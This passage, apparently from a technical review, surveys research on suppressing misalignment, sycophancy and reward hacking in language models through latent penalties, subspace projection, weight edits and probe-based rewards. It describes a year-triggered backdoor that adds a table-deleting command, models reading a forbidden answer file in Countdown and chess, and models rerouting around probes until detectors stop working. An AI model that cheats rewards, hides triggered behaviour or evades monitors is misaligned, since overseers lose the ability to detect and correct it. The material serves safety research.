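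However, this patch replaces the whole activation, including everything the first 20 layers had computed about the current token, so it can't identify which directions carried the misalignment. The later layers might still have learned new ways to read those directions. A second patching test replaced activations only on the prompt, one layer at a time. It reduced misalignment more at early layers than at late ones, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu treat this result as weak evidence.

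To find which directions at layer 20 the model was now using, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their three-stage selection, this time comparing the original model with the one in which misalignment had returned. They found 20 latents that could still induce and repair misalignment. These averaged 14 points on the combined score, against 24 for the first set. The second set may have scored lower partly because the second model had less misalignment to repair.

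Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the best explanation is incomplete coverage, with the earlier layers coming to represent the same thing in other ways. The freezing and patching results together are strong evidence that the signal was present by layer 20. The claim that it ran through different latents rests mainly on the second selection, and steering shows what a latent can do but doesn't prove that the model was relying on it. Another possibility, which they don't list, is that some of the original 20 latents had risen again on the test prompts. The penalty's near-zero value doesn't rule this out, because the penalty covers only the training answers.

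### Blocking the new latents too

If incomplete coverage is the problem, penalising the new latents should help. Ustaomeroglu and Qu pooled the candidates from both selections into a set of 100 and repeated the long training runs. Misalignment was lower than with the original 20 at every epoch and penalty strength they compared.

This supports the idea that penalising more latents leaves the network fewer ways to produce the unwanted behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the network was relying on the rediscovered latents, because the new set was also five times as large. In the earlier comparison of latent sets, size mattered a great deal, while the source of the latents hardly mattered. Testing a set of 100 latents that excluded the rediscovered ones would have separated the effect of size from the effect of including them.

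Larger sets also interfered more with the training task. In the waterbird experiments, re-estimating the penalised direction every 50 steps kept it current as the network changed. Doing the same with BLOCK-EM would mean steering the model along hundreds of latents and judging the answers at every update, which would take far more compute than recomputing a difference of means. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest penalising several layers or adjusting $\lambda$ during training as next steps.

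### A penalty that follows the concept

An adversarial penalty changes during fine-tuning because its probe trains along with the model. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applied one to language models whose behaviour depends on a cue in the prompt. The concern is that a model might detect when it is being tested and behave well only then. The adversary is a small nonlinear probe that reads the cue at the last layer, and a coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

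In the sycophancy test, the model was trained to answer that the Earth is a sphere if the user's profile read "Scientist" and flat if it read "Flat Earther". In the time-triggered test, the model learned to write a harmless database query when the prompt gave the year as 2025, and to add a command that deletes the table when the year was 2026. The correct training answer depended entirely on the cue in both tests, so the penalty and the task loss directly conflicted. Santos-Grueiro raised $\alpha$ gradually from 0 to 1 during training.

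| Model | Sycophancy | Time-triggered deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stopped only when $\alpha$ was near 1 | Never stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stopped near 0.375, then returned | Stopped between about 0.56 and 0.75, then returned |

In Qwen, strong pressure suppressed sycophancy but did not affect the time-triggered behaviour, and the year remained decodable with the probe throughout. In Llama, both behaviours stopped, then returned as the pressure kept rising. Santos-Grueiro suggests that the model had re-encoded the cue in a form that the penalty didn't reach. If so, the model rerouted around an adaptive penalty, but the paper doesn't test for the new encoding.

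The tests are also too small to show much about either behaviour. Each used a single pair of training texts, and the sycophancy pair was repeated 60 times. Training lasted 80 steps. Each measurement of the unwanted behaviour used one fixed prompt, and the model always chose its most likely next token, so a behaviour "returns" when that one answer changes back. Because $\alpha$ rose with every step, an apparent effect of stronger pressure could equally be an effect of longer training. The learning rate was ten times higher in the time-triggered test, which alone might explain why that behaviour was harder to suppress. Santos-Grueiro also planned separate runs at fixed strengths to rule out effects of the gradual increase, but the strength listed for sycophancy in Qwen is 0.06, far from the value at which the behaviour stopped.

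In Qwen, the probe's accuracy on the sycophancy cue fell to chance when $\alpha$ was about 0.5, but the model's answer to the flat-earther was still that the Earth is flat until $\alpha$ had almost doubled.

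## Projecting out a subspace during and after fine-tuning

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 latents, longer training brought misalignment back. Nadaf instead tested a projection on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He took the directions from the original model, so his method, unlike BLOCK-EM, doesn't need a misaligned model to start from.

### Finding the subspace before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for directions that encode who is speaking rather than what is said. The model answered a question under a neutral system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), then read its answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as a writer of dangerously reckless guidance and once after a prompt describing a careful, helpful writer. The answer's tokens were the same both times, so any difference in their activations must have come from the prompts. He averaged the activations over the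 answer and subtracted one average from the other, using twelve pairs of prompts in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code.

For each domain, he pooled the differences from 24 middle layers and kept the four directions that best account for them. To compare two domains, write each set of four as the columns of a matrix $U$, with the columns perpendicular and of length 1. The overlap is

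$$\tfrac14\,\lVert U_a^\top U_b\rVert_F^2,$$

where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries. It is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average over the six pairs of domains was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size, so the model represents a reckless writer in much the same way whatever the subject.

Writing style does not seem to explain this overlap, although contrasts such as formal versus casual overlapped even more across domains (0.801). When Nadaf combined the four domains into one shared subspace for the reckless writer and another for style, the two overlapped by only 0.182.

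For the interventions, he used a version with up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, out of 48, and saved it before any fine-tuning. To check whether these directions affect behaviour, he added the leading one to the original model's activations. Adding it at 20% of the typical activation length made 5.6% of answers misaligned, and adding it at 30% made 45.4% misaligned. Random vectors of the same lengths produced no misaligned answers. At 50%, fewer than one answer in twenty was still coherent.

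### Results by timing and place

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while projecting out the saved directions at those three layers. The projection also applied to the gradient during backpropagation, so earlier layers received no training signal through those directions. He turned the projection off before testing.

In other runs, he applied the projection only while an already misaligned model was generating text, or applied it to the weight gradients instead of the activations. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The last column gives the share of answers to financial questions that were still bad advice.

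| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Bad financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without projection | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Subspace projected out during training | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace projected out during training | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| Published misaligned model, unchanged | 27.9% | – |
| Subspace projected out during generation | 17.7% | – |
| Random subspace projected out during generation | 28.2% | – |
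| Fine-tuning two kinds of matrix, gradients unfiltered | 26.7% | 0.801 |
| Subspace projected out of those gradients | 26.6% | 0.819 |
| Only the part of those gradients in the subspace kept | 11.5% | 0.507 |

With projection during training, none of the 2,100 answers pooled from three training runs were misaligned. Average coherence rose from 86 to 96, so incoherent output doesn't explain the lack of misaligned answers. After a second epoch, 0.024% of answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% without the projection. Projection also gave a misalignment rate of 0.0% when the training data were bad advice about extreme sports.

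The saved directions partly overlapped with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, with an average cosine of 0.565, so the projection might have worked by disturbing that character in general. But when Nadaf removed the overlap from the directions before projecting, misalignment was still 0.0%.

### Why timing matters

Projecting out the same subspace during generation removed only 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%. Fine-tuning had already changed the weights by then, and the behaviour could also depend on directions outside the subspace. The projection was applied at only three layers, so the layers in between could restore the deleted component, as they can in any frozen network. Nadaf could not tell whether the remaining 64% persisted because the behaviour used other directions or because the projection was too weak.

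Removal after training was also partial in a model other than his. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice and then projected out a difference of means between its misaligned and aligned answers. Misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8% when they projected it out in the most effective group of layers. Projecting it out in every layer reduced misalignment to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

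They also built a direction from the original model by prompting it to act evil or ethical. With this direction added, up to 11.5% of the original model's answers were misaligned, but projecting it out of the fine-tuned model didn't reduce misalignment in the layers where they compared it. So a fine-tuned model may not rely on a direction that can produce the same behaviour. Nadaf's directions also came from the original model, which may be one reason they removed only about a third of the misalignment after training.

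When the projection is applied throughout training, gradient descent can't learn to use the subspace. The linear theory described earlier predicts that the network will rebuild a deleted concept in other directions if doing so lowers the training loss, but here it apparently didn't. Perhaps the subspace covered the concept so well that the network couldn't easily learn another way to represent it.

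Training may also have found another route that worked only with the projection on. With the projection off at test time, the later layers again received the original model's signal along these directions, which on ordinary prompts may indicate a careful speaker. If the new weights produced bad advice only without that signal, switching the projection off would have hidden the behaviour. Testing the trained model with the projection still on would distinguish between these explanations, but Nadaf's conditions don't include that test.

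### Why place matters

Projecting the subspace out of the weight gradients had no effect. In these runs, Nadaf trained adapters only on the two kinds of matrix that write into the residual stream, one in the attention layer and one in the MLP. This projection prevented the adapters from learning to write along the saved directions.

This leaves a gap because the original matrices can still write there. Suppose a matrix $W$ multiplies a vector $z$, its adapter adds $\Delta W$, and $v$ is one of the saved directions. The amount written along $v$ is

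$$v^\top W z + v^\top \Delta W z.$$

The filter keeps the second term at zero, but earlier adapters can change $z$, which changes the first term. For example, suppose $W$ adds half of one entry of $z$ along $v$. If training raises that entry from 1 to 3, the component along $v$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5, even though no adapter added anything along $v$. The projection on activations removes the component regardless of which matrix produced it.

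When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, 11.5% of the model's answers were still misaligned, though it also learned much less of the financial task. The activation runs trained seven kinds of matrix rather than two, so each result has to be compared with its own control.

### What else the projection removed

The protected model no longer performed the financial task itself. Nadaf had required in advance that the rate of bad financial advice stay within 5 percentage points of the unprotected model's rate, but it fell by 90 points, from 90.2% to zero.

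The unwanted behaviour and the trained behaviour were both bad advice, so the projection may have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character, and the measurements can't rule this out. The financial score came from the same alignment judge as the main result, with a threshold of 50 instead of 30, so anything that made all the answers look well-behaved would also have reduced that score to zero. A model fine-tuned on harmless data kept a perfect score under the projection, but this is weak evidence for the same reason. Nadaf didn't test, for example, whether the projected model could still write a convincing villain.

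A related experiment suggests that the worry is justified. Nadaf found eight directions in weight space along which misaligned models' weights had changed, and prevented fine-tuning from changing weights along them. He measured the effect with a *margin*, the log-probability of a fixed misaligned continuation minus that of a fixed aligned one. The constraint lowered the margin for broad misalignment by 0.54, compared with 0.15 when random directions were blocked. It also lowered a similar margin for portraying a bad character on request, from 9.31 to 3.50, while blocking random directions left that ability intact.

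The random control in the main experiment has a weakness too. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average about 0.08% of a 5,120-dimensional activation's squared length, so deleting it should have little effect. The persona subspace contains much more. A better control would delete an unrelated subspace that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace, but Nadaf didn't run one. He also drew only one random subspace, and all of his experiments used a single model.

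Drake and Eberstadt provide better evidence that a projection can spare the trained task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code using LoRA, projected out one persona direction during training, and switched the projection off for testing. Across three training runs, misalignment fell from about 5% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, while projecting out a random direction left it between 4.4% and 6.0%. They report the trained skill for one run, in which 8.0% of the model's coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% under the random projection. This score measures the security of code, not the alignment of answers, so a general improvement in alignment wouldn't automatically lower it.

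That projection reduced misalignment without eliminating it, and the direction came from models already misaligned by training on insecure code, so a developer would have to train such a model first. Drake and Eberstadt note that an earlier method, concept ablation fine-tuning, had reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a related coding model by projecting out directions during training.

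### Subtracting a direction instead of projecting it out

Steering away from a persona direction during training can make misalignment worse, even though it seems milder than projecting the direction out. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while subtracting a fixed multiple of the direction at three layers, then removed the steering before testing. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over three training runs.

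| Model | No steering | Persona direction subtracted | Random direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | Between 15.5% and 19.4% in each run |
| 32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

In one of the 7B runs, the rate rose from 24% to 51%, the figure Nadaf cites. The rate rose in all six runs, so a single random seed doesn't explain the increase.

Subtraction replaces $h$ with $h - sv$, where $s$ is fixed. Unlike a projection, it leaves the component along $v$ free to vary. Suppose the model fits the bad advice best when later layers receive a component of 3. With $s = 4$, earlier layers can learn to write 7, so that the later layers still receive 3. When the steering stops, the later layers receive 7, and the model is more misaligned than it would have been without steering. Under a projection, the later layers receive zero whether the earlier ones write 3 or 7, so increasing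 the component does not improve the fit during training.

Subtraction and projection also differ in their gradients. If the component along $v$ is $a$ before the operation, it is $a - s$ after subtraction and 0 after projection. The derivative with respect to $a$ is 1 for subtraction and 0 for projection, so subtraction leaves the training signal along $v$ unchanged and projection blocks it. Preventative steering uses the same compensation in the opposite direction.

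Drake and Eberstadt also interpret the rise as compensation, but they think the training data matter too. In their view, the persona is a shortcut for learning to write insecure code, so removing it forces the model to learn the narrow skill some other way. With openly harmful advice, the persona is part of the solution, and removing it can backfire. But their code experiment used projection and LoRA, while their medical experiment used subtraction and full fine-tuning, so either of these differences could also explain the results. Nadaf's projection prevented misalignment from openly harmful advice about finance and sports, which makes the operation a more likely explanation than the data. He also used LoRA, however, so the fine-tuning method could still be responsible.

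### Editing the weights after training

A developer who discovers misalignment only after training might try to cut the responsible directions out of the weights. Nadaf tried three such edits, all of which apply

$$W' = (I - UU^\top)\,W$$

to matrices that write into the residual stream. The columns of $U$ are the directions to delete. After the edit, an edited matrix can no longer write along them.

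One edit targeted a direction meant to represent a standing disposition to misbehave but not the ability to portray a bad character. Deleting that direction from the original model lowered the margin for misalignment by 0.23 and the margin for portrayal by 0.46. The difference between these drops wasn't statistically significant, so there was no sign that the edit selectively removed misalignment.

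Another edit deleted the persona directions from the weight changes that fine-tuning had made in three published misaligned models. It didn't selectively reduce misalignment in any of them. The deleted part made up 0.3% of the total weight change, about what a random subspace of the same size would contain.

Nadaf ran a re-injection test on the last edit, which deleted the persona directions from the outputs of six matrices in the original model, two at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. He added the persona signal back to the activations in increasing doses. The misalignment margin began to rise at a dose of 0.15, the same as in the unedited model, and then rose slightly faster. If the edit had removed the model's capacity for this kind of misalignment, a larger dose should have been necessary. When he extracted the persona directions again, this time from the edited model, about 97% of what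 he found lay inside the deleted subspace.

Both results make sense given where the edit acts. It changed only 6 of the model's 96 matrices of this kind, so the other 90 could still write along the deleted directions. It also left the layers that read those directions unchanged, so a signal added from outside could still have its usual effect. A projection applied to the activations at every layer would have deleted the added signal too.

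The re-injection test started from the original model, which wasn't misaligned. It shows that the edit didn't protect against a push towards misalignment, but it doesn't show that a trained disposition survived the edit. All three experiments relied on margins, without generating and judging any answers. They also mapped directions in the activations onto the weights in the same simple way, so their agreement is stronger evidence against that mapping than against weight editing in general. Nadaf didn't try deleting the weight-space directions that misaligned models use.

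### Fine-tuning a model after an edit

Later training may undo an edit that works at first. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested this with refusal in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, because refusal is easy to delete and to measure. The deleted behaviour here is desirable, but the mathematics is the same as for an unwanted one.

They edited five models with the formula above. In the three Llama models, they deleted a refusal direction from every layer's writing matrices. In Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, they reduced it by amounts that varied between layers. They then trained all the weights in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate 262,144 example answers from a general-purpose dataset. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models learned to produce answers that scored highly on a reward model trained to predict human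 preferences. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then RLHF | Unedited, then supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
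| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under RLHF. Nobody had chosen the data to undo the edit, and Glass and colleagues estimate that only about 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, which would be roughly 260.

The last column matters for SOLAR-10.7B because the same training raised the unedited model's refusal rate to 0.79. Although the edited model's rate returned to slightly above the original 0.60, it stayed below 0.79, so the edit still had some effect. Measured against 0.79, the edited model recovered about 77% of what the edit had removed.

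RLHF doesn't necessarily preserve an edit better than supervised fine-tuning. The two procedures used different datasets, and the learning rate for RLHF was ten times lower. The supervised data also included written refusals for the model to imitate, whereas RLHF could reinforce a refusal only if the model produced one, which the edited models rarely did. Glass and colleagues also edited the models to give shorter answers. Under supervised fine-tuning, that edit kept its full effect in the three Llama models but lost most of it in Qwen and all of it in SOLAR. Glass and colleagues attribute this edit's better average result to the data, which contained little that would discourage short answers.

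The original edit remained almost entirely in place in every run. Let $E$ be the change that the edit made to the weights and $F$ the change that later training made. The fraction of the edit that training reversed is

$$-\frac{\langle F, E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^2},$$

where $\langle F, E\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. It would be 1 if training had restored the old weights. The largest value in any of the 20 runs was 0.0079, and the average was 0.0009.

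Training changed what the matrices wrote along the refusal direction more than what they wrote along random directions. But in the runs with complete deletion, these changes were almost perpendicular to the old weights, with an average cosine of 0.071. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models restored refusal through other mechanisms.

This is probably rerouting, but the weights alone don't prove that the behaviour left the deleted direction. Suppose a matrix originally wrote along the refusal direction with weights $(10, 0)$ on two inputs. The edit changes these weights to $(0, 0)$, and training then moves them to $(0, 0.2)$. By the formula, training has reversed none of the edit. But if the second input is 50 on harmful requests, the matrix writes $0.2 \times 50 = 10$ along the deleted direction, as much as it wrote before the edit when the first input was 1.

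One could find out which happened by deleting the refusal direction from the retrained model again. If refusals disappeared, they had come back along the old direction, but if they persisted, they must depend on another one. Glass and colleagues expect refusals to persist but didn't run the test. In either case, checking that an edit is still present in the weights doesn't show that it still controls the behaviour.

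### Why the rates can't be ranked against those for penalties

Misalignment was 0.0% after Nadaf's projection and 2.8% under the strongest BLOCK-EM penalty, but this doesn't show that projection works better. The studies used different models, prompts and judges, and their unprotected models were misaligned in 27.7% and 40% of answers.

Such choices can change a rate by more than the gap between the methods. Nadaf scored the same answers from his injection experiment in two ways, which differed in how he averaged over prompts and whether he counted answers close to the training domain. At the highest usable dose, one gave 45.4% misalignment and the other 58.3%. The type of fine-tuning also matters. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same insecure code without any protection, and found misalignment rates of 3.4% with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning.

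Over most of the range of penalty strengths, the BLOCK-EM models kept giving the bad financial advice they were trained to give, while Nadaf's model stopped giving it. To rank the methods fairly, one would have to apply both to the same directions in the same model, with the same training data and test prompts, and compare them at equal performance on the trained task.

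## Penalties in preference training and reinforcement learning

The models in the last two sections mostly learned to imitate answers that someone else had written. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. A developer with a detector for an unwanted behaviour can subtract the detector's score from the reward instead of adding it to the loss, and this choice affects what training changes.

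### Two ways to use a score

Suppose a model cheats with probability $p$, and a probe on its activations gives cheating answers a score of $s$ and honest ones a score of 0. The average score is $ps$, and a small change in the weights alters it by

$$d(ps) = s\,dp + p\,ds.$$

The first term comes from the model writing different answers. The second comes from the same answers getting a different score, which can happen because the probe reads activations that the model computes. With $p = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, the average is 0.5. Training can lower it to 0.25 by halving how often the model cheats, or by moving the activations until the probe gives cheating a score of only 0.5, which leaves the model cheating as often as before.

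Fel and colleagues derive a general version. For an answer $\tau$ that the model writes with probability $\pi(\tau)$, the gradient of the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl(s(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl(\nabla s(\tau)\bigr).$$

Subtracting the score from the reward treats the score as a constant, so the gradient includes only the first term. Adding the score to the loss and backpropagating through the scored activations also includes the second term.

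Even without the second term, an answer's score $s$ can drift as a side effect of training, because every update changes weights that also compute the activations. A developer can prevent this by having a frozen copy of the original model read each answer and computing the score from the copy's activations, so that the same text always gets the same score.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

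Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, a chosen one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. If $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, then, leaving aside a correction for length, the margin

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}$$

measures how far the model has shifted towards the chosen reply. The loss falls as the margin rises.

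*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic at this stage. In the test, the model answers a factual multiple-choice question and then receives an objection, whether or not its answer is correct. Sycophancy is measured by how often the model changes its answer. The likely cause is that a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen replies in the training data, while a much smaller and less sycophantic model wrote the rejected ones. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic, and OLMo may learn the general difference between the two, including a trait that hardly any single pair of replies displays. Fel and colleagues used a language model to look for sycophancy in the data, and it flagged under 1% of the examples, with more flags among the rejected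 replies than the chosen ones.

Searching for bad examples therefore turns up little. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs, with only weak effects. Fel and colleagues removed 30,000 using a better direction, which reduced sycophancy slightly. They also tried inoculation prompting and adjusting the reward for individual replies. Both worked about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by making the model learn less of everything.

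A penalty on reliance worked much better. Fel and colleagues penalised the margin's dependence on a sycophancy direction, using gradient times input. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, while average accuracy on six benchmarks rose about as much as under ordinary DPO. The penalty also worked on models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1 each time. The evidence is weakest for the largest model, because ordinary DPO made it only slightly more sycophantic.

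Preventative steering did moderately well. The shuffle and noise penalties, which had worked on the waterbirds, failed. Fel and colleagues suspect that these penalties only work with training examples that show the behaviour.

The experiment doesn't test the penalty on preference data that favour agreement. Throughout training, the average difference between chosen and rejected activations had a cosine below 0.1 with the original sycophancy direction, so the model could learn almost everything from the pairs without becoming sycophantic. A developer whose data consistently favour flattering replies would face a harder problem, because the penalty would oppose the preference loss.

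The penalty seems to have worked mainly by changing the outputs of the lower layers. Fel and colleagues copied blocks of the penalised model into the model trained with ordinary DPO. Copying five consecutive blocks, ending at the penalised layer or one layer after it, transferred up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and left the benchmark average within 0.6 points. Copying single blocks from above the penalised layer transferred none of the reduction.

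### Cheating in the Countdown game

In the sycophancy experiment, the data rewarded the behaviour only indirectly. Fel and colleagues designed their second test so that cheating would increase the reward. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, plays Countdown, in which it must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The prompt gives a range that contains the target. A file called target.txt holds the exact number, but the prompt forbids opening it. A solution on attempt $n$ earns $0.8 + 0.2/n$, so a solution on the first attempt earns 1 and one on the fifth earns 0.84. The model can earn the full reward by opening the file, or by noticing that the target is always the lowest number in the range.

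Training generates 32 tries at each problem and favours those that beat the group's average. To penalise cheating, Fel and colleagues took each try's highest component along a cheating direction at layer 19, measured in standard deviations from the group's average, and subtracted up to 0.4 times this number from the reward. A try two standard deviations above the average could therefore lose 0.8. One version of the direction was a probe trained on the model's own permitted and forbidden file accesses. Another, unrelated to Countdown, was a difference of means between honest and cheating solutions to synthetic programming tasks. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes this approach.

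Afterwards they tested the models on 512 chess puzzles without any training on chess. A forbidden file again held the solution.

| Training on Countdown | Countdown: cheated | Countdown: solved honestly | Chess: cheated | Chess: solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty, score from the model itself | Almost never | 96–98% | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
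| Penalty, score from a frozen model | Almost never | 96–98% | At most 0.4% | 71% |

Ordinary training reached 100% cheating in ten updates, and a penalty on a random direction made no difference. Discarding the cheating attempts before each update prevented the behaviour in only one of three runs. The other penalties nearly ended cheating within about ten updates in every run, whether or not the gradient passed through the score.

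The transfer to chess is real but narrow, because in both games the model can cheat by reading a file that contains the answer. A model that has learned to leave such files alone might still cheat in other ways. The frozen model's lead in chess is also hard to interpret, because that model, Qwen3.6-35B, was different and larger.

### Harmful answers

For harmfulness, two groups have used an internal score as the main training signal, one through the loss and the other through the reward. Libon and colleagues did the first, in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They started from two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed. The model answers a prompt, a probe gives each token of the answer a score $z$, and the loss adds

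$$\max(0,\ 1+z).$$

A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the penalty, and a token with a score of −1 or below adds nothing. A second term keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

With a frozen probe, this loss fell to zero, but the answers stayed harmful. A judge model rated them above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmful activations had moved across the probe's boundary, and the harmless ones had shifted with them. For example, if harmful tokens score 2 and harmless ones −2, subtracting 3 from both gives −1 and −5. The loss on both is then zero, but the scores are still 4 apart.

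Updating the probe after every step made this escape much harder, and harmfulness fell. But at the checkpoints that Libon and colleagues selected, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. When asked how to make a bomb, Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other answers were garbled, especially Mistral's. The loss specifies what the activations should not contain, but not what a good answer would be. The method worked better for honesty. On a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, it raised Qwen3-14B's score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and the answers stayed coherent.

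Fel and colleagues used the same two models and prompts and turned the score into a reward. A frozen copy of the original model processes each answer, and a difference of means between harmful and safe answers gives every token a harm score. Each token's penalty is its own harm score plus the scores of later tokens, discounted by distance. With a discount of 0.5, three tokens with harm scores of 0, 0 and 4 receive penalties of 1, 2 and 4, so training also discourages the words that lead up to a harmful passage.

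They compared checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original benchmark performance and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts. The table also gives the model's harmfulness when it is forced to begin its answer by agreeing, and the share of prompts it answered from a second safe set that was not used to select checkpoints.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | With a forced opening | Safe prompts answered | New safe prompts answered |
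|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral, probe loss | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral, frozen-model reward | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 67% |
| Llama, original | 0.71 | 0.71 | 98% | 89% |
| Llama, probe loss | 0.19 | 0.21 | 90% | 86% |
| Llama, frozen-model reward | 0.01 | 0.02 | 86% | 81% |

The reward almost eliminated harmful answers, while no strength of the probe loss brought harmfulness below 0.15 within the same limits. However, Mistral refused more prompts when trained with the reward. It only just met the 80% requirement on the prompts used for selection, and it answered 67% of the new ones, compared with 91% when trained with the probe loss.

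The difference is not due only to using a reward. Fel and colleagues also changed the direction. When they replaced the difference of means with linear probes, still as a reward from the frozen model, harmfulness with a forced opening rose to between 0.31 and 0.44, which is worse than with the probe loss. They also tuned three settings of their own method but only the strength of the probe loss, and ran each setting once.

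None of the three experiments by Fel and colleagues includes a network trained with a projection. Their projection baselines are all in image classifiers, so the language model results compare penalties only with other penalties, rewards and changes to the data. Libon and colleagues come closest to testing a hard constraint. They compared their fine-tuning method on Mistral with one that leaves the weights unchanged and projects the model's activations, as it generates text, into a region that several probes classify as safe. Fine-tuning gave less harmful answers for the same benchmark performance. But the projection is applied to a finished model, so the experiment again partly compares intervening during training with intervening afterwards.

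### Does training against a detector destroy it?

Some AI safety researchers think nobody should train models this way. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training an AI with interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes him together with an earlier warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." On this view, a detector is valuable because it has never been used in training. Once a developer trains against it, a low score may mean that the model has improved or that the detector has stopped working.

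The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda disagrees in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that whether internal proxies are worse than others is an empirical question. According to one reply to his post, which gives the critics' case in more detail, developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning and then its activations, but they have nothing deeper to check if they train on the activations.

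*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) notes that research has found that using detectors in training can produce either honest behaviour or evasion of the detector. Fel and colleagues measured the probes' performance in all three of their experiments. The table gives AUROC, except for Countdown, where it gives accuracy averaged over the two classes.

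| Experiment | Gradient through the activations? | Original detector, before | Original detector, after | New linear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Yes | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Countdown | Yes | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Countdown | No | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmlessness, 50 updates | Yes | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmlessness, 50 updates | No | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | – |
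| Harmlessness, 400 updates (Mistral) | Yes | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |

The critics are right that the original detector becomes unreliable when the gradient passes through it. In Countdown it ended up not far above chance, although the model had stopped cheating. In the longest Mistral run it ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Using the detector's score as a reward damaged the detector far less. One control isolated the probe loss as the cause. Adding it to a method that otherwise left the activations alone lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama.

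*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) found a similar difference in a separate experiment. Penalties on the reward kept cheating near zero in all three runs, while most penalties in the loss eventually failed. By step 720, none of the detectors used in the loss flagged known examples of cheating at their original thresholds, even in runs where the model still rarely cheated.

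Fel and colleagues reply that the concept remained readable, because a new linear probe worked well in every experiment. Libon and colleagues, who don't share Goodfire's stake in the answer, got the same result. After they trained models against probes updated at every step, new linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. This is also evidence against one of Nanda's worries, that regularly retraining the probe would teach a model to represent the concept in ways no probe can easily read.

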